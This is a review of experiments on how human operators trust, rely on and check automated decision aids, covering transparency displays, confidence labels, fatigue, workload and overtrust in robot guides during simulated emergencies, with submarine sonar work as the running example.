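| Sensible choice of where to look | Frequent checks of dangerous contacts and few of others | Make mistakes costlier or checks quicker |
| Overload | Slow responses to a secondary task | Reduce the number of contacts |
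| Mind wandering | Reports of unrelated thoughts during quiet periods | Give the operator more to do |
| Lost awareness | Wrong answers about the contact's recent movements | Display its recent movements |
| A mistake that is hard to spot | A careful check followed by acceptance | Give the same contact to people without automation |

No single measure would be enough. Eye tracking can show that an operator looked at a label, but not that they thought about it. An operator could score well on general situation awareness and still be unaware of the one contact that mattered. Operators also need to rate their trust in the specific function that fails.

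Asking about trust can also alert people to a coming failure. If researchers asked only when a failure was about to happen, participants would soon learn to check the display after each question. Griffiths and colleagues avoided this by asking every three minutes, so only six of the 30 sets of questions came just before a failure.

A single surprise failure gives only one yes-or-no result per participant, which makes it hard to estimate differences between kinds of automation precisely. If 18 of 30 people notice the failure with one kind and 12 of 30 notice it with another, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 45, so an experiment of that size could miss a difference large enough to matter at sea.

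If researchers showed each participant more failures, participants would start to expect them. After the first failure, researchers would be measuring how operators respond to automation they know can be wrong. To study how operators respond to a failure after a long run of success, researchers need either many participants who each experience one failure or repeated sessions with long periods of reliable automation in between.

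## When do operators accept wrong advice or reject right advice?

When a decision aid often makes mistakes, operators know that some of its advice is wrong, but not which advice. Researchers at UWA have studied this problem mainly with the Recommender, the scripted aid that proposes an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Participants have to compare the aid's conclusion with the data on their screens, as a sonar operator would with an automatic classification, although the task does not involve submarines.

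Most remedies researchers have tested make the aid more transparent, so that it shows more of its purpose, its reasons and the expected result of its advice. A remedy can help operators tell right advice from wrong, or it can make them accept more or less advice, whether it is right or wrong.

### What the operator sees, and how researchers score the choice

In the mission described earlier, a storm adds 10 minutes to vehicle 1's 30-minute journey, which makes vehicle 2 the right choice. The map shows the original figures and marks the storm with a symbol, a "T" for time and the number 10.

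The experiments differ in how much of the Recommender's reasoning they add to this screen.

| Display | What the operator can see |
|---|---|
| Basic | The three weights, with taller rows for heavier ones |
| Summary | Also the Recommender's final figures, as bars |
| Detailed | Also which conditions it counted, and how much it added or subtracted for each |

Suppose the Recommender fails to account for the storm and recommends vehicle 1. In the summary display, the bar for vehicle 1's arrival time shows 30 minutes. To catch the mistake, the operator has to find the storm on the map, add 10 minutes to the 30 shown and notice that the bar is too short. In the detailed display, no storm symbol appears above the bar, so the operator can find the mistake by comparing symbols.

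When the Recommender's plan was right, Gegoff and colleagues gave participants credit only if they chose it and correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. For example, if the Recommender counts the storm as 8 minutes instead of 10 but still proposes the right vehicle, an operator who accepts the plan and calls the information accurate gets no credit. After each mission, participants learned whether the plan, the information and their own answers were right.

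This scoring makes disuse harder to measure. A participant who loses credit on a mission where the plan was right may have rejected good advice, or may have accepted it without noticing a harmless error.

### Low and high reliability

In Gegoff and colleagues' study, 193 participants used a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable, with either the summary or the detailed display. The researchers did not tell participants these percentages, but described the 65% version as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% version as highly reliable but imperfect. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect these descriptions as well as participants' experience with the Recommender.

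With the summary display, people who had the less reliable aid got credit for right advice much less often than people who had the more reliable one, a difference of about one standard deviation. With the detailed display, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the extra detail prevented the disuse that an unreliable aid would otherwise cause. The less reliable aid also made more harmless errors for participants to miss, but this does not explain the result, because the same pattern appeared in the 90 missions that were identical for both groups. Some of what the researchers call disuse may still have been a failure to spot harmless errors.

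People still misused the aids when they had the detailed display, accepting 35% of the wrong advice from the more reliable aid and 24% from the less reliable one. With the summary display, people accepted 33% of the more reliable aid's wrong advice, so the extra detail made little difference for that aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the details less closely when the aid was usually right, which may be a sensible use of time. The evidence for this is limited because the more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations, and reliability had no significant effect on misuse when the researchers combined the two displays.

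People appropriately trusted the more reliable aid more, with an average rating of 3.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. Making the aid more transparent with a detailed display did not change trust, but it cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. Correct decisions were also faster with the more reliable aid, at 14.3 seconds compared with 17.2, but workload was not clearly lower.

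The detailed display appears to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. The share of right advice they got credit for rose from 88% to 94%, with no measurable change in how much wrong advice they accepted.

### Reasons and confidence ratings

An aid can also warn operators that a recommendation is doubtful. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared such warnings with detailed reasons. Its 131 participants completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the detailed one, using a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. For 67 of them, each recommendation was also labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched the aid's actual accuracy.

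The first two columns below compare the displays for all participants. The last two compare missions with different labels, using only the participants who saw labels.

| | Basic display | Detailed display | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (disuse) | 14% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | 28% | 27% | 26% | 36% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
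| Criterion (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 | 4.47 | 4.18 |

The detailed display made people better at telling right advice from wrong (a higher d′) and more willing to agree with the Recommender (a more negative criterion). Both changes reduced disuse, or rejecting right advice, but their effects on misuse, or accepting wrong advice, cancelled out. According to the signal-detection formulas, the higher d′ would have cut misuse from about 26% to about 20% if the criterion had stayed the same. Average trust rose slightly, from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5.

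When the labels showed high confidence, people accepted more of the Recommender's advice, both right and wrong, and decided faster. Across all missions, people with labels did no better than people without them, and the labels did not make the detailed display more useful.

The labels could hardly have produced a large benefit in this experiment, though. An operator with a d′ of 1.85 who always set the best possible criterion, and for whom both kinds of mistake were equally bad, would make about 86% correct decisions without the labels and 88% with them. "Somewhat confident" means that four in ten recommendations are wrong, but the operator still has to work out which ones. The participants also remained too cautious when confidence was high. They got about 44 of every 50 such missions right, and would have got 45 right by accepting all the advice.

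### Does the recommendation make people careless?

If detailed reasons make people more likely to agree, one possible solution is to show the reasons without the recommendation. Operators would then have to reach their own conclusions, so they might study the information more closely. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* tested this with 142 students. Each student worked both with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and without them. One group saw no added information, and the others saw either the summary or the detailed display.

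Without a recommendation, people were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate (94% correct, compared with 93% with a recommendation). But they chose the right vehicle less often (85% of the time, compared with 89%) and took 1.3 seconds longer to make a correct choice. People who had both a recommendation and added information were 91% accurate, while the Recommender alone was 82.5% accurate, so they were correcting some of its mistakes.

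The added information significantly improved choices only when it accompanied a recommendation. However, its benefit did not differ significantly between the conditions with and without a recommendation (p = 0.28), so it may also be useful without one.

Operators made correct decisions faster with the detailed display than with the summary display, taking an average of 15.7 seconds rather than 19.9. Their workload was also lower (52.9 compared with 59.3) and their trust higher (2.57 compared with 2.14). A probable reason is that the summary display leaves the operator to reconstruct the Recommender's calculations, while the detailed display shows them. But operators with no added information were fastest, at 14.2 seconds, so reading the reasons still took time.

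### Letting operators choose how much to see

Operators might pay more attention to an explanation they asked for. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose between the basic and detailed displays on each mission, and compared these missions with ones where the researchers chose. The Recommender was 80% reliable.

In the first experiment, 73 students looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a display. They chose the detailed one on 39% of missions, and they rated those missions as harder on average (5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest). The size of the penalty for a mistake made no significant difference to their choice. In the second experiment, 88 different students started each mission with the basic display and could click for more. They did so on 43% of missions, but 21 students never did and 12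 always did.

Letting people choose their display did not help them tell right advice from wrong in either experiment. In the first, having a choice made people more willing to agree with the Recommender than the basic display did, and they reported a higher workload than when the researchers set the display. In the second, the researchers found no such increase in workload, but trust was slightly higher with a choice than with the basic display alone.

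The researchers could not tell whether the explanations helped on the missions where people requested them, since those missions were probably harder. This pattern of requests also suggests a danger for a control room, because an operator who asks for reasons only when a contact seems difficult will not see the reasons for a wrong label on one that seems easy, perhaps a trawler with a loud, clear sound.

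Unexpectedly, the fixed detailed display did not clearly improve discrimination in these two experiments either. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that varying the display between missions in the first experiment may have stopped people from developing a routine. In the second experiment, where each display had its own block of 50 missions, the detailed display improved discrimination in the last block but not in the first, so some of its benefit may depend on practice.

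The researchers pooled all six of their group's experiments that compared the basic and detailed displays. On average, the detailed display improved speed, trust and discrimination between right and wrong advice, and it reduced workload. It also made people more willing to agree with advice overall. They accepted right advice more often but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. This is good evidence about students doing one task, and it suggests that detailed reasons do more to stop people rejecting right advice than to stop them accepting wrong advice.

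### Advice on avoiding a collision

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students working online steer a surface ship in a simplified simulation while another ship approached from the right. An aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn, and participants then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and respond. The rules they had learned favour turning right to pass behind the other ship.

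Caskade gave each turn three penalties, each from 0 to 1, for passing close to the other ship, straying off course and breaking the rules. It recommended the turn with the lower total. Suppose a left turn gets penalties of 0.2, 0.1 and 1, and a right turn gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The totals are 1.3 and 1.5, so Caskade recommends turning left even though this breaks the rules.

In an earlier experiment, Caskade's algorithm did not include the rules, and people followed 48% of its correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues added the rules and told 72 new participants about the change. These participants followed 61% of the correct left-turn advice. Operators may be more willing to accept that there is good reason to break a rule if they know the aid has taken that rule into account.

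The explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the algorithm had also changed and nobody used the new version without an explanation. Participants were still poor at telling right advice from wrong, following 72% of Caskade's correct advice to turn and 68% of its wrong advice. Participants in the earlier experiment had followed 85% of the wrong advice, so this was an improvement, but each participant received only four wrong recommendations. The paper contradicts itself on whether ships passed at safer distances than before.

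In a second experiment, half of 56 new participants also saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage. This percentage varied with the difficulty of the problem, which depended on how much left and right turns differed in safety.

| Problem | Displayed confidence | Correct turn advice | How often participants followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
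| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

Displaying confidence percentages made no significant difference to trust, safety or how often people followed the advice. People who saw the percentages accepted 76% of the correct advice and 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 75% and 51% for people who did not. The display therefore did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

The percentages were also a poor guide to Caskade's accuracy, because they varied by only 15 points while its actual accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%. Participants could not tell that advice rated 78% was always right. They may also have recognised the hard problems by looking at the ships, in which case the percentage added little.

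People relied on Caskade less when a problem was hard, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers suggest that people noticed its mistakes on hard problems and lost trust. This is plausible but untested, because participants rated their trust only once, at the end.

People who trusted Caskade more tended to follow it more. The correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment, and in the second it was 0.59 for people who saw confidence percentages and 0.67 for people who did not. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 20%, 35% and 45% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Following the advice may also increase trust, since people who follow an aid and do well have a reason to rate it highly afterwards. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between people's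 trust in automation and their dependence on it.

### Explanations that operators have to hear

Explanations can also interfere with the work. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) tested spoken explanations for the US Navy, which was considering automated crew members for training on the P-8A, a submarine-hunting aircraft. Instead of simulating the aircraft's mission, they had 45 people play a game in which they caught fish using five drones. Three drones reported what they detected, and players gave spoken orders to the other two.

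With low transparency, a drone that could not drop its line reported only "Error". With medium transparency, it added that the problem was with deployment, and with high transparency, it also gave the cause, such as running out of a certain bait. Players in the high-transparency group reported a higher workload than those in the low-transparency group, especially in mental demand and time pressure. They were not significantly more accurate at catching fish, more aware of the situation or more trusting of the drones. Bond and colleagues think the long reports overloaded players, who had to wait for a gap before giving an order.

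The experiment had only 14 to 16 people in each group, so it could have missed modest benefits. It also did not measure how often players accepted or rejected advice, so it provides no evidence about discrimination. Bond and colleagues recommend low transparency or letting users choose. In the vehicle task, letting people choose did not improve discrimination, but they were choosing what to see on a screen. Choice may help more with spoken reports, because people can turn off reports that would otherwise interrupt them.

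The experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Choosing a vehicle | Steering a ship | Fishing with drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of explanation | Symbols and bars next to the advice | Instructions beforehand, or a percentage | Spoken reports |
| What the operator could check it against | Exact figures on the map | Their own prediction of two ships' paths | The map and other reports |
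| Other work | None | None | Following five drones and giving orders |

The most important difference is probably whether the explanation helps the operator find a mistake. In the vehicle task, the map is always correct, so any mismatch between the map and the bars shows an error. A confidence percentage only suggests there may be an error somewhere, and a general account of Caskade's algorithm does not show whether it has misjudged a particular ship. The ship task was also more uncertain, because the other ship's path could curve unpredictably.

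Operators could check a sonar classifier in a similar way if it displayed the frequencies it used beside the sound's actual frequencies. An automatic range estimate would be harder to check this way, because a badly wrong track can still fit the bearings.

### Trust as the ability to predict mistakes

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, propose the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model to explain why some information helps operators and some does not. The model defines trust as a person's confidence in their ability to predict when the automation will make mistakes, which is narrower than Lee and See's definition. A sonar operator who knows that a classifier always fails near the coast could have high trust in this narrower sense, yet never use its labels there.

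According to the model, people learn to trust automation by repeatedly predicting what it will do. An operator uses what they know about the automation to predict how it will perform in the present conditions, then sees what happens. A correct prediction increases their confidence, and a wrong one reduces it and prompts them to revise their understanding. Reliability, appearance and other features affect trust only if they help people make better predictions. A human face might therefore raise expectations of an aid at first, but the effect should fade unless the face helps operators predict when the aid will fail.

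Carter and colleagues tested this with an online submarine periscope simulator. Participants saw 96 pictures of ships and had to identify each as a warship or merchant ship and say which way it was heading. An aid called SAM gave spoken advice on both, and it got both right only 50% of the time. SAM appeared to some people as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. It also had one of three voices: a monotone, one whose pitch rose and fell at random, or one that sounded certain when it was right and questioning when it was wrong. For example, if SAM with this third voice had the heading right but mistook a warship for a merchant ship, it said "merchant" as if asking a question.

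The researchers analysed data from 93 of their 98 participants. Discrimination (d′) averaged 4.54 among people who heard the meaningful voice, compared with 2.16 for the random voice and 2.06 for the monotone. The meaningful-voice group's discrimination also improved between the first 16 ships and the last 16. They were more confident in the advice they accepted and reported more trust than people who heard the monotone. The robot's appearance made no detectable difference to trust or discrimination.

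Participants rated the two expressive voices about equally human-like, but only the one with a meaningful tone improved discrimination, so the benefit came from what the tone conveyed. The result for appearance is less conclusive because participants did not rate the robot as more human-like than the lens, although a separate group who saw both images did.

The meaningful voice was unusually effective because it cast doubt on all of SAM's wrong advice and none of its right advice. Participants had learned and practised what the tones meant, so they could have decided whether to accept the advice without looking at the ship. A real classifier can't detect exactly which of its answers are wrong, and if it could, its designers could have it withhold those answers. The experiment also had no group that received the same warnings as text or a red outline, so it can't show that a natural-sounding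 voice is a better way to give them.

Participants could have predicted every one of SAM's mistakes from the weather and the ship's distance, without the voice. SAM was right on every ship in clear weather and wrong on every ship in fog. Its overall accuracy was 67% for near ships and 33% for far ones, so in haze it must have been right on every near ship and wrong on every far one. The researchers had told all participants that SAM performed poorly in haze and fog, especially at long range. Yet people without the meaningful voice did only about as well as someone who accepted all advice in clear weather, rejected all of it in fog and guessed at random in haze, which would give a d′ of about 1.9.

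This partly supports the model, since people benefited when SAM stated plainly what they could have worked out for themselves. But it also undermines one of the model's tests. Carter and colleagues predicted that people with the other two voices would not improve with experience, because they lacked the information to predict SAM's errors. Those people could have predicted the errors from the weather and the range. The evidence on whether the monotone group improved was inconclusive.

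The confidence displays are harder for the model to explain. It predicts that information about the likelihood of error will improve calibration in any form, but neither display improved discrimination, even though the Recommender's labels were accurate and Caskade's percentages at least ranked the problems correctly. Supporters of the model could reply that the displays conveyed too little to make errors much more predictable. Researchers could test this by making SAM's questioning tone correct 60%, 80% or 100% of the time and giving other participants the same warnings as text. If the model is right, discrimination should improve as the warnings become more accurate, and the voice should outperform the text only if people understand it more easily.

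## What do fatigue, workload and danger do to trust and reliance?

A submarine operator may have to judge an aid's advice after a night without sleep, while tracking too many contacts, or in fear of a collision, and each condition affects trust and reliance differently. Trained sonar operators who stayed awake for 24 hours trusted their aid less by the end but used it about as much as before. In simulated air traffic control, students who felt busier or more tired than usual caught fewer of the automation's failures. In virtual emergencies, most people followed a robot towards danger after watching it get lost, though nobody has shown that fear was the reason.

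### Trust after a night without sleep

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested active-duty military personnel who had trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They recruited 41 people and analysed 36, because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake.

Each person did four searches, at 7 am, 6 pm, half past midnight and 7 am the next day. They gave up caffeine and nicotine for the day, and a wristband recorded whether they had slept. Each search could take up to three hours and covered a stretch of seabed with ten targets, five of a type the operator had orders to prioritise. An aid drew a dashed circle around anything that looked like a priority target. The operator accepted or rejected each circle, labelled the object and rated their confidence from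 1 to 5. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates, which are secret because they match those of systems in service, stayed the same throughout.

Everyone did one of the two daytime searches without the aid. The "rested" column below comes from the other daytime search.

| With the aid | Rested | 12:30 am | 7 am next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | About 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
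| Priority targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Correct circles rejected (disuse) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong circles accepted (misuse) | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

When exhausted, operators worked faster and found about as many targets as when rested. Their trust fell by half a point, but their separate distrust score did not change.

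The match between confidence and accuracy is the chance that an operator was more confident about one of their correct detections, picked at random, than about one of their false alarms, also picked at random. Ties count as half, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not distinguish correct detections from false alarms. The match fell because operators became surer of their false alarms, whose average confidence rose from 2.11 to 2.46, while confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. Commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object, so a tired operator's mistakes could waste more of the commanders' effort.

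The fall in trust did not make operators reject more of the aid's advice. Signal-detection sensitivity (d′), calculated from the average rates of disuse and misuse, was about 1.40 for rested operators and 1.60 in the last session. The criterion (c) was close to zero both times, at −0.08 and −0.06. It should have risen if lower trust had made operators demand more evidence before they accepted a circle. A researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly expected disuse to grow.

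Smith and colleagues judged these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The data fit a fall in trust between the rested and final sessions about 25 times better than no change, and a poorer match between confidence and accuracy about 5 times better. For disuse, the data fit no change nearly 10 times better than a change. For misuse the ratio was 1.01, so the experiment gives no evidence either way on whether tired operators accept more wrong advice, and a modest change remains possible.

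The operators' "steady" performance was also not especially accurate. Their false-alarm rate was 82% when rested and 73% at night. These figures make the operators look worse than they were, because the measure leaves out all the empty seabed they rightly ignored. Someone who wrongly marks 16 objects and correctly deals with four others has a rate of 16 out of 20, or 80%. The rate can show whether operators got worse during the night, but it is a poor guide to how often they would raise a false alarm on a real mission.

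### Was it tiredness, or three sessions with the aid?

Nobody searched without the aid at night, so the experiment cannot show that the aid protected operators from fatigue. Rested operators got no measurable help from it, finding 79.4% of priority targets with the aid and 78.7% without it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, trained operators without an aid also kept up their performance through a sleepless night. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are more likely to explain why performance held up.

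Some of the later improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator, which would hide any harm from fatigue. People who first used the aid at 7 am had a false-alarm rate of 87%, compared with 77% for people who first used it at 6 pm, after a morning search without it.

The result for trust has a similar problem. By the end of the last session, the average operator had spent more than four hours with the aid and had rejected many of its circles, which could have lowered trust even in a well-rested person. Smith and colleagues argue against this explanation because operators' ratings of their familiarity with the aid did not change. But an operator might feel familiar with an aid after one session and still lose patience with its false alarms by the third. The researchers themselves conclude that fatigue, repeated use or both could explain the result.

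A second group that did the same searches over several days, while rested, would separate the two. Smith and colleagues could not arrange this because the operators were available only briefly during their training.

The conditions were also easier than on some real missions. Every search contained ten targets, whereas operators at sea may find none, and participants could watch television or play games between the night sessions. A tired operator who has seen nothing for hours might do worse than the participants did.

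### Workload and tiredness before a failure

Fatigue can also build up over a few hours of work. Griffiths and colleagues measured this kind of fatigue in their air traffic control experiment with 204 students, where the automation missed six conflicts. The session lasted about four hours, including training. Students regularly rated their workload, fatigue and engagement, each from 1 to 10, as well as their trust.

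For each missed conflict, the researchers averaged a student's last two ratings before it and compared the result with that student's average for the whole experiment. For example, if a student's workload ratings averaged 5 overall and 6 just before a missed conflict, workload was one point above that student's normal level.

The table shows how the chance of resolving a missed conflict changed when a rating was one point above the student's own average.

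| Rating | All students | Lower-degree automation | Higher-degree automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times less likely | 2.02 times less likely | 1.51 times less likely |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times less likely | 1.71 times less likely | No clear relationship |
| Trust | 1.36 times more likely | 1.54 times more likely | No clear relationship |

The figures come from logistic regression, so they describe changes in the odds. Suppose a student normally resolves 70% of missed conflicts (odds of 7 to 3). An extra point of workload would reduce the rate to about 57%, and an extra point of fatigue would reduce it to about 63%. An extra point of trust would raise it to about 76%.

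With the lower-degree automation, which only highlighted possible conflicts, each extra point of workload also went with a 5.8-second delay. Students who were more tired than their peers resolved fewer conflicts too, though the difference was smaller, a factor of 1.13 per point of fatigue.

Students using the higher-degree automation did worse when their workload rose, even though the automation was resolving most conflicts for them. This counts against the idea that people miss the automation's failures mainly because they have too little to do, since a higher workload should then have helped. But more engaged students responded 3.4 seconds faster for each point of engagement above the group's average, so inattention may still have played some part.

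The experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of workload and fatigue, because the researchers manipulated neither and students who felt busy also tended to feel tired. Griffiths and colleagues analysed each rating in a separate model, so some of the apparent effect of fatigue could be due to workload. Crowded airspace might also have both raised workload and made the missed conflict harder to see.

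The two kinds of automation may differ less than they appear to in the table. When the researchers allowed the relationships to vary with the degree of automation, their model did not predict recoveries any better. The absence of relationships for higher-degree automation could be due to chance.

Tired students missed more, but exhausted sonar operators did not. The operators' training probably helped, and they could also search the seabed at their own pace and return to anything they had marked. An air traffic controller has to notice a conflict before the aircraft come too close, and a motion analyst with a closing contact also faces a deadline. The sonar operators' steady performance may therefore not extend to motion analysts.

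### When rising trust helps and when it hurts

The positive result for trust conflicts with the group's 2022 experiment on higher-degree automation. In that experiment, students recovered about 9.8 seconds more slowly when their trust rose by one point, mainly if they were already among the most trusting.

Calibration, or how closely a student's trust matches the automation's reliability, could reconcile the two results. The newer automation was 80% reliable throughout, so a student whose trust rose could end up closer to the right level or above it. A suspicious student might learn which conflicts the automation tends to miss, and so both trust it more and watch it more effectively. A student who already trusted it too much might stop watching after seeing a few more successes. This would explain why rising trust did most harm among the most trusting students.

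Griffiths and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, which fits Carter and colleagues' definition of trust as confidence in predicting the automation's mistakes. The lower-degree automation may also have made this learning easier, because its users had to judge every highlighted pair of aircraft themselves.

Neither experiment tested the idea directly, because a trust rating does not measure whether a student could predict the automation's next mistake. Researchers could test it by asking students which kinds of conflict the automation will miss, then checking whether trust helps only those who answer correctly.

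The two findings may also conflict less than they seem to. The newer experiment used the same higher-degree automation but did not reproduce the 2022 result, which could therefore have been due to chance. Students in the newer experiment had also first spent an hour judging conflicts by hand and reported more fatigue and workload, which might have changed how they used the automation. The findings also concern different outcomes, since the first was about how quickly students resolved a conflict and the second was about whether they resolved it at all.

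### Following a robot towards a fire

Researchers led by the University of California, Merced (UC Merced) used virtual reality to study people who, unlike these participants, had reason to be afraid, although the setting was a building and the automation was a robot guide. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five participants followed the robot into simulated mortal danger after seeing it lose its way and admit its mistakes.

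The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), about 300 university students took part. They began in a detailed virtual copy of the real laboratory. During a tour, the robot took two wrong turns and acknowledged both. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, students smelled smoke and felt warm air from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass.

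| What the robot did | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Told them to follow it (both robots) | 59% passed a safe exit or hiding place and went towards the danger |
| Told them to follow it (humanoid robot) | 69% followed |
| Told them to follow it (other robot) | 49% followed |
| Shut down | 100% escaped or hid |

The last row matters most because it shows that people took the danger seriously and could save themselves. The robot's instructions must therefore have changed what many of them did.

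Students may have followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tried to prevent this in an earlier version of the shooting scenario, described in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. In a first, peaceful building, the robot told participants they could go anywhere, then followed them while they explored for two minutes. It later explained that any visible exit would take them onwards. When the shooting began in the second building, a large whiteboard offered a place to hide, and other characters escaped through nearby exits. The robot first suggested poor hiding places and then headed for a distant exit near the gunman.

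These precautions make simple obedience less likely, but following the robot shows reliance, which could have causes other than trust. Participants who liked the robot were more likely to follow it, so some may have wanted company. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook suggests that people may feel less responsible for a decision when a robot is "in charge". A frightened sailor might accept an aid's classification for the same reason, even while doubting it.

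### Did danger increase their trust?

The UC Merced researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their instinct to stay with others. This is plausible, but their comparisons cannot confirm it because everyone faced an emergency and the groups differed only in the robot's behavior or appearance. Measuring the effect of danger would require giving some participants equally bad directions in a calm building. If 59% of them walked past the exit, as in the emergency, danger would have made no difference, while a figure of 90% would mean that danger had made people less willing to follow the robot.

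People also follow faulty robots when the emergency is staged in a real building. Georgia Tech Research Institute reported in 2016 that participants in a mock fire obeyed a robot whose earlier behaviour should have made them doubt it. Paul Robinette, one of the researchers, told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants (88%) followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it for more instructions and three left through the marked emergency exit. The robots and buildings differed from those in the virtual reality tests, so the result doesn't show that virtual reality makes people more cautious.

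*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* provides a fairer comparison by repeating a physical experiment in a matching virtual building. Participants were reading an article when a fire alarm sounded, and a robot tried to lead them past familiar exits to a distant one. Their choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were similar in both settings.

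People can make similar choices in virtual and real settings for different reasons. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked beside real robots based their trust on being near the robots and watching them, while people in the virtual version based it on results. The first group described their workload as physical strain and time pressure, and the second as prediction and planning. A virtual emergency may therefore be a better guide to which exit people choose than to how stressed they would feel.

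Researchers can make a staged emergency only so realistic. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that people who believe the emergency is real could panic and hurt themselves.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested a task that resembles classifying a sonar contact more than choosing an exit does. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians using uncertain evidence, and a robot then gave its opinion. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random, so relying on it could not improve their decisions. About two-thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). The lives at stake were imaginary and participants were not in danger themselves,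 so the result applies to high-stakes decisions but not to the effects of fear.

The robot's appearance mattered less in that task. People trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one, and it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In Carter and colleagues' periscope experiment, a robot's face had no detectable effect on trust either. These results contrast with the 20-point gap between the two robots in the virtual emergencies. Appearance may matter more when people have to follow a robot through a building than when they have to judge a label, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

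### Time pressure and fear in submarine tasks

A burning corridor is a poor model of danger in a control room, where the operator usually learns of it from a changing bearing or a raised voice. Simulated submarine tasks are closer to the real work, but the ComTET and CRUSE experiments that made these tasks harder mostly did so by adding contacts, which affects workload. The researchers were studying how teams work and did not measure trust in a decision aid.

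The sonar game from Bath and Thales, which has a countdown and an AI assistant, comes closest to studying trust under pressure, but its designers had no results when they described it in 2024. So none of these submarine or sonar simulations has yet shown how time pressure or fear affects trust.

Studies of other tasks have not filled the gap. The F-16 experiment cannot isolate the effect of hostile boats on trust, because the missions with boats also had a different pattern of good and bad advice. Better evidence could come from Hansol Rheem's research on rescuers who train with robots in tense, hurried situations, described in Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026).

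There is reason to expect time pressure to change reliance even if trust stays the same. Checking a label is worthwhile only if the time it takes matters less than the expected harm of a mistake. Suppose an operator believes that a label has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong label would do as much harm as losing 30 minutes. The expected harm is 1.5 minutes, so a one-minute check is worth making. If other contacts are waiting and each minute of the operator's attention is worth three, the same check uses the equivalent of three minutes and is no longer worth making. The operator then accepts the label unchecked, but trusts the aid as much as before.

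Danger has the opposite effect in this calculation. If a wrong label could now do as much harm as losing 90 minutes, the expected harm rises to 4.5 minutes and the check is worthwhile again, even in a rush. A frightened operator might still skip it, particularly if stress narrows attention, as the UC Merced researchers suggest. An emergency makes mistakes more harmful and also leaves less time, so an experiment that only compared calm with crisis could not show which of the two had changed the operator's behaviour.

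## How do automation and shared information change the team?

In a control room, an operator who accepts a wrong label usually passes it on to other people, who may question it or use it in their own work. The experiments on whole teams at Southampton and UWA varied the seating, the team size and what appeared on the screens. These experiments show how information moves through a team, and an aid's mistakes would probably spread the same way, but the experiments did not measure trust in an AI teammate.

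### How researchers score a team

CRUSE, the Australian simulator, scores the accuracy of the tactical picture by comparing each contact's estimated position with its true one. ComTET studies at Southampton have mostly counted the tasks a team completes, such as detecting a contact or creating a solution. The two measures can give different results, because a team that revises a solution four times has completed four tasks even if each revision made the solution worse.

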